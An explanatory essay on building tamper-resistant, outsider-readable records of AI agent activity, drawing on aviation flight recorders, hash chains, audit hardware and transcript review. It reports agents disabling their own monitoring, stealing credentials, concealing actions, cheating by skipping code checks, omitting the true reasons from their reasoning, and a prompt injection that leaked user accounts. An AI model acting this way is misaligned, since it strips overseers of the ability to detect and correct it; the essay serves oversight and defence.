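On aircraft, the usual problem is power. In December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 179 people. ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash* reported that both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash. According to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*, the leading theory at first was that the aircraft had lost all electrical power, because it stopped broadcasting its position at the same time. The aircraft reportedly had no backup battery for its voice recorder (The Korea Times, 2025).

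American design rules require such a battery, which must take over automatically and run the voice recorder and its cockpit microphone for about ten minutes (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The voice recorder must also have a separate container from the data recorder, and no single electrical failure outside the recorders may disable both. At Muan, a battery of this kind could have saved the cockpit sound from the last four minutes, but not the flight data, because it doesn't power the data recorder.

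Computer logs are also at risk from intruders, who have a motive to destroy them. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that investigators saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they examined.

There is less evidence of agents tampering with their own records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something, but in none of the listed incidents had an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked automated systems that evaluated their performance, without affecting the records those systems reviewed, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The version of METR's list cited here predates October, when OpenAI reported two cases of agents weakening their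 own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An operator can mislead investigators without forging anything, by keeping quiet about a record that nobody else knows exists. Aviation deals with this by having the NTSB take the recorders to its own laboratory after an accident. Before an accident, the operator has far more control. One US operating rule in the Code of Federal Regulations even permits a voice recorder that can erase anything more than 15 minutes old. An aircraft recorder therefore becomes independent of its operator mainly because an accident has happened. Many AI incidents have no comparable event to trigger a change of custody, so an AI service's recorder needs to be independent of the operator from the start.

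### Five places to keep the record

The table runs from the least separate arrangement to the most.

| Where the record is | If the agent's machine is lost | Against an intruder with administrator access to that machine | Against the agent | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log file the agent can write to | Lost | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Separate process on the same machine | Lost | No protection | Works while the agent has ordinary permissions | No protection |
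| Gateway on another machine | Safe | Safe if the intruder can't log in to the gateway | Safe if the agent can't log in to the gateway | No protection |
| Separate audit device | Safe if the device survives | Earlier entries safe | Earlier entries safe | Depends on who holds the deletion key |
| Copy at another organisation | Safe once sent | Safe once sent | Safe once sent | Safe once sent |

The record that takes the least time and storage is a file that the agent's own software writes. In the tests for *Agent Flight Recorder*, the logging design mentioned earlier, a plain log entry took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Such a file helps developers find ordinary bugs, but it contains only what the software reports, and anyone who takes over the agent can rewrite it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied agents that people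 run on their own computers and found that most keep a simple, poorly protected log. They could alter the log in three of the four programs they tested.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. The operating system can provide some of this protection with almost no overhead by letting a program add lines to a log but not change or delete old ones.

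A separate process can record the agent from outside its code. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The recorder captures the agent's exchanges with the model, as well as which programs start afterwards, which files they open and which network addresses they contact. It links the exchanges to this activity by timing, by which program started which, and by text that appears in both, such as a file name.

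In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from opening the page to sending the file, whereas an agent's own log might contain only a successful call to run a script. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average, but Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with it and three times without it.

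This kind of recorder can still miss activity on its own machine. Pirch and colleagues monitored their tests with the same Linux feature and had to extend their monitor to follow programs that an agent launched indirectly. The recorder also captures nothing that a tool does on another machine. Zheng and colleagues' data collection points are "tamper-proof", as they describe them, only while the agent has ordinary permissions. An agent with administrator access could switch the monitor off, and OpenAI's agents gained such access more than once in 2026.

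A gateway on another machine keeps its log even if the agent's machine crashes or an intruder takes over that machine. It adds little delay for an AI agent. At two milliseconds per call, 200 calls would add less than half a second to a session that might last hours. But the gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses an agent deleting local files or finding another route to the internet. Running a kernel recorder as well helps. If the kernel's log contains an outgoing connection missing from the gateway's, something has probably bypassed the gateway.

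The second machine also needs its own passwords and keys. Insurance Journal describes another attack on July 19, in which OpenAI's agents stole company credentials and tampered with the company's cloud environment. If a gateway had accepted the same credentials, putting it on another machine would have given it little protection.

### A recorder in its own box

HardLog, an audit device by Ahmad and colleagues, is built most like an aircraft recorder. It is a small computer with its own power supply and storage, made from $120 worth of parts, and it plugs into the machine it monitors. The machine can add entries, but the device deletes them only on a command from an administrator with the right cryptographic key.

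An intruder who takes over a machine can alter any log entries still in its memory, and earlier systems could leave entries there for ten seconds or more. HardLog limits this delay according to how useful an event is to an attacker. Before a program starts or a permission changes, the machine must wait until HardLog's device has received everything logged so far. Routine events, such as opening a file, go ahead immediately, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 6.3% on ordinary applications.

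When HardLog's storage fills up, it refuses new entries, whereas an aircraft recorder overwrites its oldest ones. The machine then pauses any program that attempts an action the log should cover, until an administrator makes room. An intruder therefore can't flood the log to push out old evidence, but could halt the machine by trying. Ahmad and colleagues expect a company computer to produce at most about a gigabyte of logs a day, so even a 64-gigabyte device should last two months.

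The operator of a chat service would probably rather lose some records than stop answering users. But if an agent can spend money or change a production database, its tool calls should probably stop when the recorder stops.

In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, a team that included all three of HardLog's designers, decided that even 15 milliseconds was too long, because a simple attack on their machine needed only about five. Their new system, OmniLog, needs no external device. It records each event in memory that the operating system can't reach before the event goes ahead. OmniLog slows programs by 3.2% to 3.6% on average, depending on the processor.

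Gandhi and colleagues also checked how much seven commonly used sets of logging rules would have captured of 164 published attacks on operating system kernels. The best set covered an average of 15.4% of the system calls in an attack, and five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. A company can therefore protect its log well and still find little useful information in it.

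An AI service can avoid most of HardLog's compromise between speed and safety by storing every tool call out of the agent's reach before carrying it out. The delay would be small because agents act far less often than operating systems do. A busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, while an agent might make one tool call every few seconds. HardLog took about six milliseconds to secure a full megabyte of entries. If every tool call waited that long, a session with 200 calls would take 1.2 seconds longer.

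Bandwidth wouldn't be a problem either. Ten million sessions a day at 70 kilobytes each come to about 8 megabytes a second, and HardLog's USB connection carried about 240. But the harness would have to send the device the transcript, because a list of the files an agent opened and the programs it started shows little about why it acted.

Some data centres already have suitable hardware. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0* describes a monitoring service that runs on a server's network card and reads the server's memory. It reports newly started programs and fingerprints of running software. The card works outside the server's operating system, which protects the monitor from an intruder on the server. But an intruder who got into the card might be able to read the server's memory too.

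None of these designs can guarantee the accuracy of what a compromised machine reports. Ahmad and colleagues disregard every entry that HardLog receives after an intruder has taken over the operating system. They also assume an honest administrator, so HardLog offers no protection against an operator who holds the deletion key.

That requires another organisation to hold a copy. Archive storage is cheap enough that price is no obstacle. But the outside organisation would still have only what the operator sent it, and it would hold the private text of billions of sessions. Most companies would refuse to hand over this text, and many of their users would object. The companies could hand over a fingerprint of the records instead.

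### What a chain of hashes can prove

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256 version. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates a hash for each entry e(i) from the entry itself and the previous hash:

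h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 1,000, the stored h(500) no longer matches the entry. Recomputing h(500) changes h(501), so they must also recompute every later hash.

However, an intruder who controls the log can recalculate all of these hashes in a fraction of a second. The edit can then be detected only if someone else saved a copy of h(500), or of any later hash, before the edit.

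Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If an intruder removes entries 901 to 1,000, the first 900 still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that later entries existed. Suppose the recorder lodges its latest hash with an outside organisation after every 60 entries. That organisation then has h(960), which proves that the log once went past entry 900. The intruder could still delete entries 961 to 1,000 undetected, so the interval between deposits limits how much someone can hide.

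To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an investigator needs every later entry, or at least a hash of each. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The recorder hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the company provides the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level, and the investigator recalculates the root. A tree with a billion entries has 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, so the proof takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A chain of the same length could require up to 32 gigabytes of hashes. The company can also prove that one transcript is genuine without disclosing any others.

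A Merkle tree doesn't reveal deleted entries at the end of a log either. An intruder can build a new tree from the shortened log, and only an earlier root stored elsewhere would expose the change.

Some logs also use secret keys that the recorder keeps replacing, an approach that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in 1999. The recorder uses a key k(i) to stamp entry i, calculates the next key as k(i+1) = H(k(i)), and destroys the old one. A trusted party elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can calculate all the others and check every stamp. An intruder who arrives after entry 900 finds only the key for entry 901. Since nobody can run H backwards, the intruder can't forge stamps for earlier entries. (Destroying an encryption key to make a record unreadable is a different technique, used for deletion.)

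The intruder can still delete the last 50 entries, but can't continue the log from entry 851 without that entry's key. The log then ends as it would after a crash. A recorder should therefore send a hash to the outside organisation at regular intervals, even when it has nothing new to record, so that the organisation notices when the hashes stop.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that an ordinary crash can interrupt the calculation of a hash, leaving a damaged log that looks as if someone has tampered with it.

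None of these methods can prove that an entry was true or complete when the recorder wrote it. If a harness keeps only the first 200 characters of each tool result, a hash chain protects only the shortened text. If an agent reports that it ran a test when it didn't, the chain proves only that the agent made the report. To check whether the test took place, investigators need a separate record, such as the kernel's log or the tool's own.

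### The Agent Flight Recorder experiment

*Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September 2026, combines several of these methods and measures what each contributes. It records every tool call or similar action as an event with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the safety rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources and environment the agent was using, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the task.

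It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning text, because that text varies between models and may contain private or proprietary information, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. This is a loss for investigators, who would have wanted that text in the EchoLeak case.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from every 100 events. It combines each tree's root with the previous result and posts the new 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The events stay with the operator, who can encrypt them.

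The main tests used computer-generated workloads of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, each repeated 30 times. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These are totals, although the paper describes them as added overhead. A plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Closing a batch took longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction. The system also added little time in a replay of 38 events from a real coding agent.

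To test detection, they edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. They also created forks, in which an operator shows different people two versions of the log that share the same beginning.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle tree added | With blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
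| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain detected changes at nine out of ten positions (90%). It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

The middle columns overstate how well the local defences work. The hash chain caught the edits because the test left the later hashes unchanged, but a capable intruder would recalculate both those hashes and the tree. The paper acknowledges that detecting after a break-in that the end of the log has been deleted requires a copy on another machine. The fork result is the strongest evidence for storing hashes outside the system, because both versions of a forked log are internally consistent.

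The researchers also searched the logs for safety checks. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured events returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose the questions and planted the failures themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller for someone investigating a real incident.

The paper lists six limits. The recorder misses actions that bypass it, and nobody can tell from the log whether an event is missing from a batch. It can't guarantee that entries written after a break-in are true. If the operator loses the events, the hash proves only that a log existed. The recorder doesn't capture the model's internal workings or messages that agents exchange through other channels, which would include a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used. Agents keep working when the blockchain is unavailable,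 which leaves more of the log unprotected. An operator can also delay posting a hash, so an outsider has to watch for late hashes.

To address actions that bypass the gateway, the paper suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove what software is running on it. An outsider could then check that the recorder's code matches the published version, but this remains a proposal.

The researchers estimate that posting the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A service with 10 million sessions a day and ten tool calls in each would produce 100 million events a day, which would cost $2,300 at the lower price. Posting once a minute instead of once every 100 events would reduce that to about $3.30 a day for 1,440 posts, however many events they covered.

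Most AI services don't need a blockchain for this. The paper says that a public log or a timestamping company may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed to trust it, and that a blockchain is justified if they haven't. A developer, its business customers and their insurers could name a trusted party in their contracts. That trusted party should publish the hashes, because a stranger whose server an agent has broken into won't have signed a contract.

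### Who can order deletion, and who investigates?

At an AI company, the administrator who can delete records is usually an employee. The company needs to delete most records on schedule, and users need to be able to remove their own conversations. But orders that delete records early for the company's benefit or lift a hold are dangerous, and should need a second approval from someone who doesn't report to the team under investigation. For serious incidents, that approval should come from someone outside the company. Immutable storage, which CISA recommends for evidence, can enforce this by blocking every deletion until a set date. The recorder should also log each deletion and who ordered it, so that an investigator can distinguish a routine gap from a suspicious one.

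*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the operator of the software that coordinates agents in a multi-agent system responsibility for keeping their logs consistent across organisations. This is practical because the operator is often the only organisation that can follow the whole chain of actions. But the operator may also be to blame for an incident, which is a good reason for another organisation to hold the hashes of the logs.

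Outside investigators have a similar problem if the company chooses what they see. METR could hardly have known to ask Anthropic for the transcripts of the January break-in, which the company's own staff found and disclosed. If a company numbers its sessions and deposits the running total with each hash, investigators can at least ask about missing numbers, but they still can't find sessions the recorder never captured.

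One objection is that a complete log is itself dangerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it may contain the agent's task, reasoning, retrieved personal data and access rights, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. A central store of logs from many companies would be an even more valuable target. The paper recommends encrypting sensitive fields, allowing access only for particular purposes, and limiting how long the logs are kept. The recorder should also remove passwords and access keys before it writes an entry, since investigators need to know which key an agent used but not the key itself.

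Companies also object that outside custody would expose their secrets, including system prompts, safety filters and customers' documents. Giving the outside custodian only hashes avoids almost all of this exposure, because a 32-byte root hash reveals nothing useful about the underlying text. But hashes don't preserve the text, so if a company destroyed an embarrassing transcript, investigators would detect the destruction without learning what the transcript contained.

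A company could instead deposit encrypted copies and keep the key, but it might then lose the key or refuse to hand it over. Splitting the key between two independent bodies would be safer, because neither could read the records alone and the company couldn't stop them from reading the records together. This is a lot of trouble for ordinary conversations, for which hashes are probably enough. Full copies make more sense for records under a hold, and for a developer's tests of agents that might break out of their environment, where privacy is less of a concern.

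The victim of an incident may also have a record that the AI company can't alter. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The edit history, which the wiki had kept for its own purposes, let outsiders establish without OpenAI's help what the agents had posted.

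Hugging Face's logs served the same purpose in July. Logs kept by outside websites are independent of the AI company's faults, agents and managers, and they cost the company nothing. But like Hugging Face's, they lack the agents' instructions and reasoning, and a small website may keep them for only a few days.

An AI company could make victims' logs more useful by having its gateway add a session identifier to every request an agent sends to an outside system. The victim could then quote the identifier in a complaint, and the company could find and preserve the right transcript in minutes. If an agent bypassed the gateway, its requests would carry no identifier, and the victim could report only a time and a network address.

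## Can an outside investigator read the records?

An investigator may have a complete log, with proof that nobody has altered it, and still not know what it means. Accident investigators had this problem when flight recorders became digital, and they solved it by standardising both the data and the documents that explain them.

### The document that turns bits into knots

A digital flight data recorder stores a long string of ones and zeros without labels. *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*, a 2005 study by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes data arranged in four-second frames, each made up of four one-second subframes. A subframe contains 64, 128, 256 or 512 "words" of 12 bits, depending on the recorder. To find the airspeed in the study's example, an analyst takes word 19 of each subframe, reads it as a number between 0 and 4,095, and multiplies it by 0.25006 to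 get knots. The bits 001000110000 make 560, or about 140 knots.

The analyst gets these instructions from a separate document called the data frame layout. Without it, the analyst would have to guess, and a wrong guess can look reasonable. A raw value of 2,065 means 516 knots if the word holds the airspeed, but half a degree in the study's example for an aileron, a control surface on the wing.

The NTSB's 2002 *Flight Data Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* tells staff to ask the airline or manufacturer for each parameter's word, bit location, range and conversion formula, along with the recorder's refit history. The conversion formulas may be proprietary, so the other parties to an investigation must accept responsibility in writing before they receive them. BEA found that airlines' documents were often incomplete or outdated and sometimes missing, which could seriously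 delay an investigation. Airlines can reprogram the unit that feeds the recorder, so a layout that was correct on delivery may be wrong a few years later.

Even with the correct layout, a recorded value can differ from the one the pilots saw. The recorder may use a different sensor from the one that feeds the pilots' instruments, especially on older aircraft. Similarly, an AI service's harness may log a prompt and then shorten it before sending it to the model.

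Aviation standardised the data stream first, under ARINC 573 and 717, with ARINC 767 for newer recorders. Sudolsky, of Boeing, credits these common formats with making equipment interchangeable and saving money over an aircraft's life. Standards for documenting the recorded data came later. Canada's transport regulator devised a standard file listing what a recorder receives, how often, in how many bits and with what conversion formula. Aviation Today (2004) reported that the regulator handed the work to an airline engineering committee because it was not a standards body itself. The result was FRED, a specification for electronic files that describe a recording system, whose current edition is ARINC's *Flight Recorder Electronic Documentation (FRED)* (2025). ARINC's *Airborne Recorder File Format* (2009) standardises the downloaded file so that laboratories need fewer kinds of readout equipment.

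American car makers, by contrast, must ensure that a tool for reading a car's event data recorder is commercially available, through a licence or some other arrangement, within 90 days of the model's first sale. This duty comes from the federal regulation that also defines the recorder's trigger. A manufacturer can keep the format secret, but a crash investigator can buy the tool without asking the manufacturer for help with each case.

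### Two attempts at a standard for AI logs

AI logs are mostly text, but they are harder to read than they look. For example, the status "OK" may mean that an airline changed a booking or only that its server received the request, and an outside investigator can't tell which without documentation.

OpenTelemetry, the tracing project, publishes "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for the information that software logs. A span is the timed record of one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model, with fields for the provider, the requested model, the model name that the provider returned, the sampling settings and the number of tokens. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends this to agents and their tools. Each span also carries the identifier of its parent, which links a tool call to the agent that made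 it.

By default, software that follows the conventions leaves out the instructions, messages and tool results because they can be sensitive and bulky. An operator who never changes that setting will have token counts for every call in an incident but none of the text.

The conventions also omit some information that no setting can add. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in versions 1.37 to 1.41, which include tool definitions, reasoning tokens and support for MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. None of the listed changes adds a record of what an agent was permitted to do or which safety rule approved an action. Engineers designed the conventions mainly for finding slow or broken software, which seldom requires those details.

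In May 2026 the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions still had "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June but had made no official release from it by August 21.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a standard called ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. According to its summary, it will provide common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. An information model defines what a log should describe and how those things are related. It need not fix a file format, so two companies could follow the same model and still produce logs that need different software to read. The standard is also meant for use with a risk management system, which probably leaves each company considerable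 freedom to decide which events to log.

ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on February 11, 2026, and the text is now a final draft. The German standards body DIN already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its entry for the project, *Artificial intelligence*. The European version may take longer, since ISO/IEC's January listing gave a planned publication date of June 2027.

### One tool call, written out

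Suppose a customer of the travel company described earlier asks its assistant to move a flight to the next day, and later complains about an $85 fee. The invented record below shows what an investigator would want for the call that changed the booking.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sent 09:14:22.318 UTC on November 18, 2026; answered 09:14:22.951 | When did it happen, and what came before it? |
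| Session | s-7f31c2 | What else did the customer and the assistant write? |
| Call | c-0009, also sent to the airline | Which entry in the airline's log is the same event? |
| Agent | Rebooking agent, build 412 | Which software made the call? |
| Parent agent | Trip assistant, call c-0004 | Who delegated the task, and in what words? |
| Model version | Hash of the exact weights | Which model chose the action, and can anyone run it again? |
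| Instructions in force | Hash of system prompt 83 | What had the travel company told the model to do? |
| Permissions | Change this customer's bookings; accept fees up to $50 | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Arguments | Booking QX7P2L; move to November 20; accept any fee | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | Confirmed; $85 charged | What did the airline's system report back? |
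| Policy decision | Approved by rule 12, which checks who owns the booking; no human approval | Which safeguard examined the call, and what did it check? |

The agent exceeded its permissions when it agreed to "any fee", and the only rule applied to the call didn't check fees. The travel company needs to fix the rule, whatever it does about the model. The investigator would next look up call c-0004 to see whether the trip assistant had passed on the $50 limit. If the log had contained only the tool's name and the word "success", the company might have concluded that the model was careless and left the rule alone.

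The company must keep the prompt and the weights that the two hashes identify for at least as long as it keeps any record that refers to them. If it deletes old prompts after 90 days and sessions after a year, it will have nine months of records whose instructions nobody can look up.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have a place for most of this record, though not for the permissions, the policy decision or the exact weights.

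### Clocks and identifiers across companies

The airline's log is useful only if investigators can match it to the travel company's. Help Net Security reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists unreliable timestamps among the faults that can make a log useless even when its source system is fully connected. If the airline's clock runs three seconds fast, its reply to one call may appear to come after the agent's next call, and an investigator could mistake cause for effect.

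Investigators can correct for this afterwards if both companies record when they sent and received each message. Suppose the travel company sends a request at time t₁ and receives the reply at t₄ by its own clock, while the airline receives the request at t₂ and replies at t₃ by its clock. If the message takes equally long in each direction, the airline's clock is ahead by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

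With t₁ = 10.00 seconds, t₂ = 13.04, t₃ = 13.24 and t₄ = 10.28, the airline's clock is 3.00 seconds ahead. The messages spent a total of 0.08 seconds in transit, so the error in that estimate is at most 0.04 seconds, however the delay was split between the two directions. An investigator can't do this calculation from a log with only one timestamp per call.

The web standard Trace Context, which OpenTelemetry uses, already defines identifiers for tracing requests. With each request, the sender attaches a 16-byte identifier for the whole chain of requests and an 8-byte identifier for the operation that made that request. The receiving company may replace both and start its own chain for security or privacy. If it does, it should at least log the incoming identifiers next to its own so that investigators can follow the chain from one company to the other.

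### Can anyone run the session again?

A log records only one run of a session. To test an explanation, an investigator would like to rerun the session with one thing changed, for example, without the hostile email in the EchoLeak case.

The same prompt can produce different outputs because services usually pick each token at random from among the likely ones. An operator can make the model always take the most likely token instead, but the output may still vary because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A model adds up a great many numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything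 after that token may then change.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the team rewrote the parts of the software in which the order of addition depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

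The fix slows the server down. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Repeating a run exactly also generally requires the same software and the same type of hardware.

Running all of a service's traffic this way would add an overhead of a third or more to make every session exactly repeatable, when investigators might examine one in a million. Investigators don't usually need exact repeats. The transcript already contains the original output, and to study a cause they can rerun the session many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. If an agent leaks a file in 60 of 100 reruns with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email was almost certainly a cause. Rare behaviour takes many more reruns to study. If an action occurs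 in 1% of runs, investigators need 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

When rerun, an agent session is more likely than a single answer to diverge from the original. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole session has only a 13% chance of matching. Investigators can rerun only the critical step instead of the whole session, starting from the logged text just before it.

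All of these methods require the model, which the developer may have retired. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. A commitment like that wouldn't cover an unreleased research model, such as the one OpenAI was testing in July 2026. At the storage prices used earlier, a developer could keep 100 such versions, at 140 gigabytes each, for about $320 a month, so cost is not a good reason to delete them. But the weights would be a target for theft, and the developer would have to protect every extra copy.

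The outside tools are harder to recreate. The airline's seats and prices have changed since November 18, and a rerun with live tools would change a real booking. Investigators can use the logged results instead, but only until the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, because the log contains no reply to that call. After that, they need a copy or simulation of the environment. If the agent has already broken out of a test environment, the new one also needs to be better isolated.

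### What reasoning text can establish

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and this text is sometimes close to a confession. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent planned in its reasoning text to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. The text showed investigators the plan as well as the act. Reasoning text is also the only record of a plan the agent doesn't finish.

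The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the experiment showed that a model can write a plausible explanation of its answer that omits what changed the answer.

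Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues describe a finding that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, which session logs do not record.

Reasoning text is most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can test by other means. If a model writes that it mistook the instructions in an email for the user's, investigators can rerun the step with the email clearly labelled as coming from a stranger. If the model still follows the instructions, the written explanation was wrong or incomplete.

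### When the reader is a model

Investigators of an AI service will usually have another model read the records first. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, which would take 20,000 people a year to read at five minutes each. Hugging Face used AI agents to read even its much shorter log.

In December 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described how it built such a reader to catch models cheating in its tests. It started with "overzealous" reviewer models because it preferred false alarms to missing a type of behaviour entirely, then had people check the results and tighten the criteria. It also gave the reviewer models examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Without the intended solution to a security puzzle, they kept mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating, and they had trouble telling from the transcript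 whether an agent had succeeded.

CAISI also combined the scores of several reviewer models, which smoothed out occasional errors by any one of them. If three reviewers each missed 20% of harmful transcripts independently, fewer than 1% would get past all three. The true figure would be higher, because models trained on similar text probably overlook similar things. Including a reviewer from a developer other than the one that made the model under investigation would help.

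For investigators, the most useful detail is that CAISI had its reviewers return the numbers of the messages that supported each finding, so that a person could go straight to them. This is a practical way to follow CISA's rule that AI tools' output is derived data, not the authoritative record. According to Help Net Security, CISA also wants agencies to have humans review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences, and to record enough about each result for someone else to review, reproduce and challenge it. For a transcript review, that means keeping the reviewer model's version and instructions with its verdict. A verdict without message numbers should carry little weight in an investigation.

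An agent may also write text meant to influence whoever reads its transcript. That text can include instructions to the reviewer model, just as an email can contain instructions to Copilot. METR argued on October 6, 2026 that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools they use to observe these systems as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

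Shared methods for analyzing transcripts are starting to appear. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others that sets out the steps, from preparing the logs to validating the scanner. The UK institute has also built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this analysis, with Meridian Labs. An outsider can run such a tool on any company's transcripts if the company supplies them in a format the tool can load.

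### Letting outsiders read

Outsiders have learned useful things from public test logs. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for testing AI models, publish the logs of submitted runs. After people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's saved history, outsiders searched those logs to work out how much the loophole had distorted the results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had given agents internet access on the same test while others had not.

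No company will publish its customers' sessions, so selected outsiders need access to investigate serious incidents. In July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that investigators be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder. They would get complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, and could interview staff. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

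By October, a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment under a high level of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and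 couldn't discuss.

This study concerned research speed, not an incident, and trade secrets may matter less in an investigation of why an agent broke into a server. Still, Anthropic controls the evidence here, whereas in aviation the NTSB does. The NTSB handbook forbids anyone to download a recorder at the accident site, and a party that does so without permission may lose its place in the investigation. Companies contribute experts to the group that examines the data, but the NTSB decides what to release. METR reads the records at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic decides which of them the public may hear about. Readers can learn that important evidence exists, but they must trust METR's interpretation of it.

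### Readout drills

An organisation can find out whether its records are readable before it needs them. In Britain, airlines must have flight data recorders read out on a schedule. Investigators recommended that the airline give the readout facility the data frame layout for the particular installation, and the CAA, the British regulator, set out to address that recommendation.

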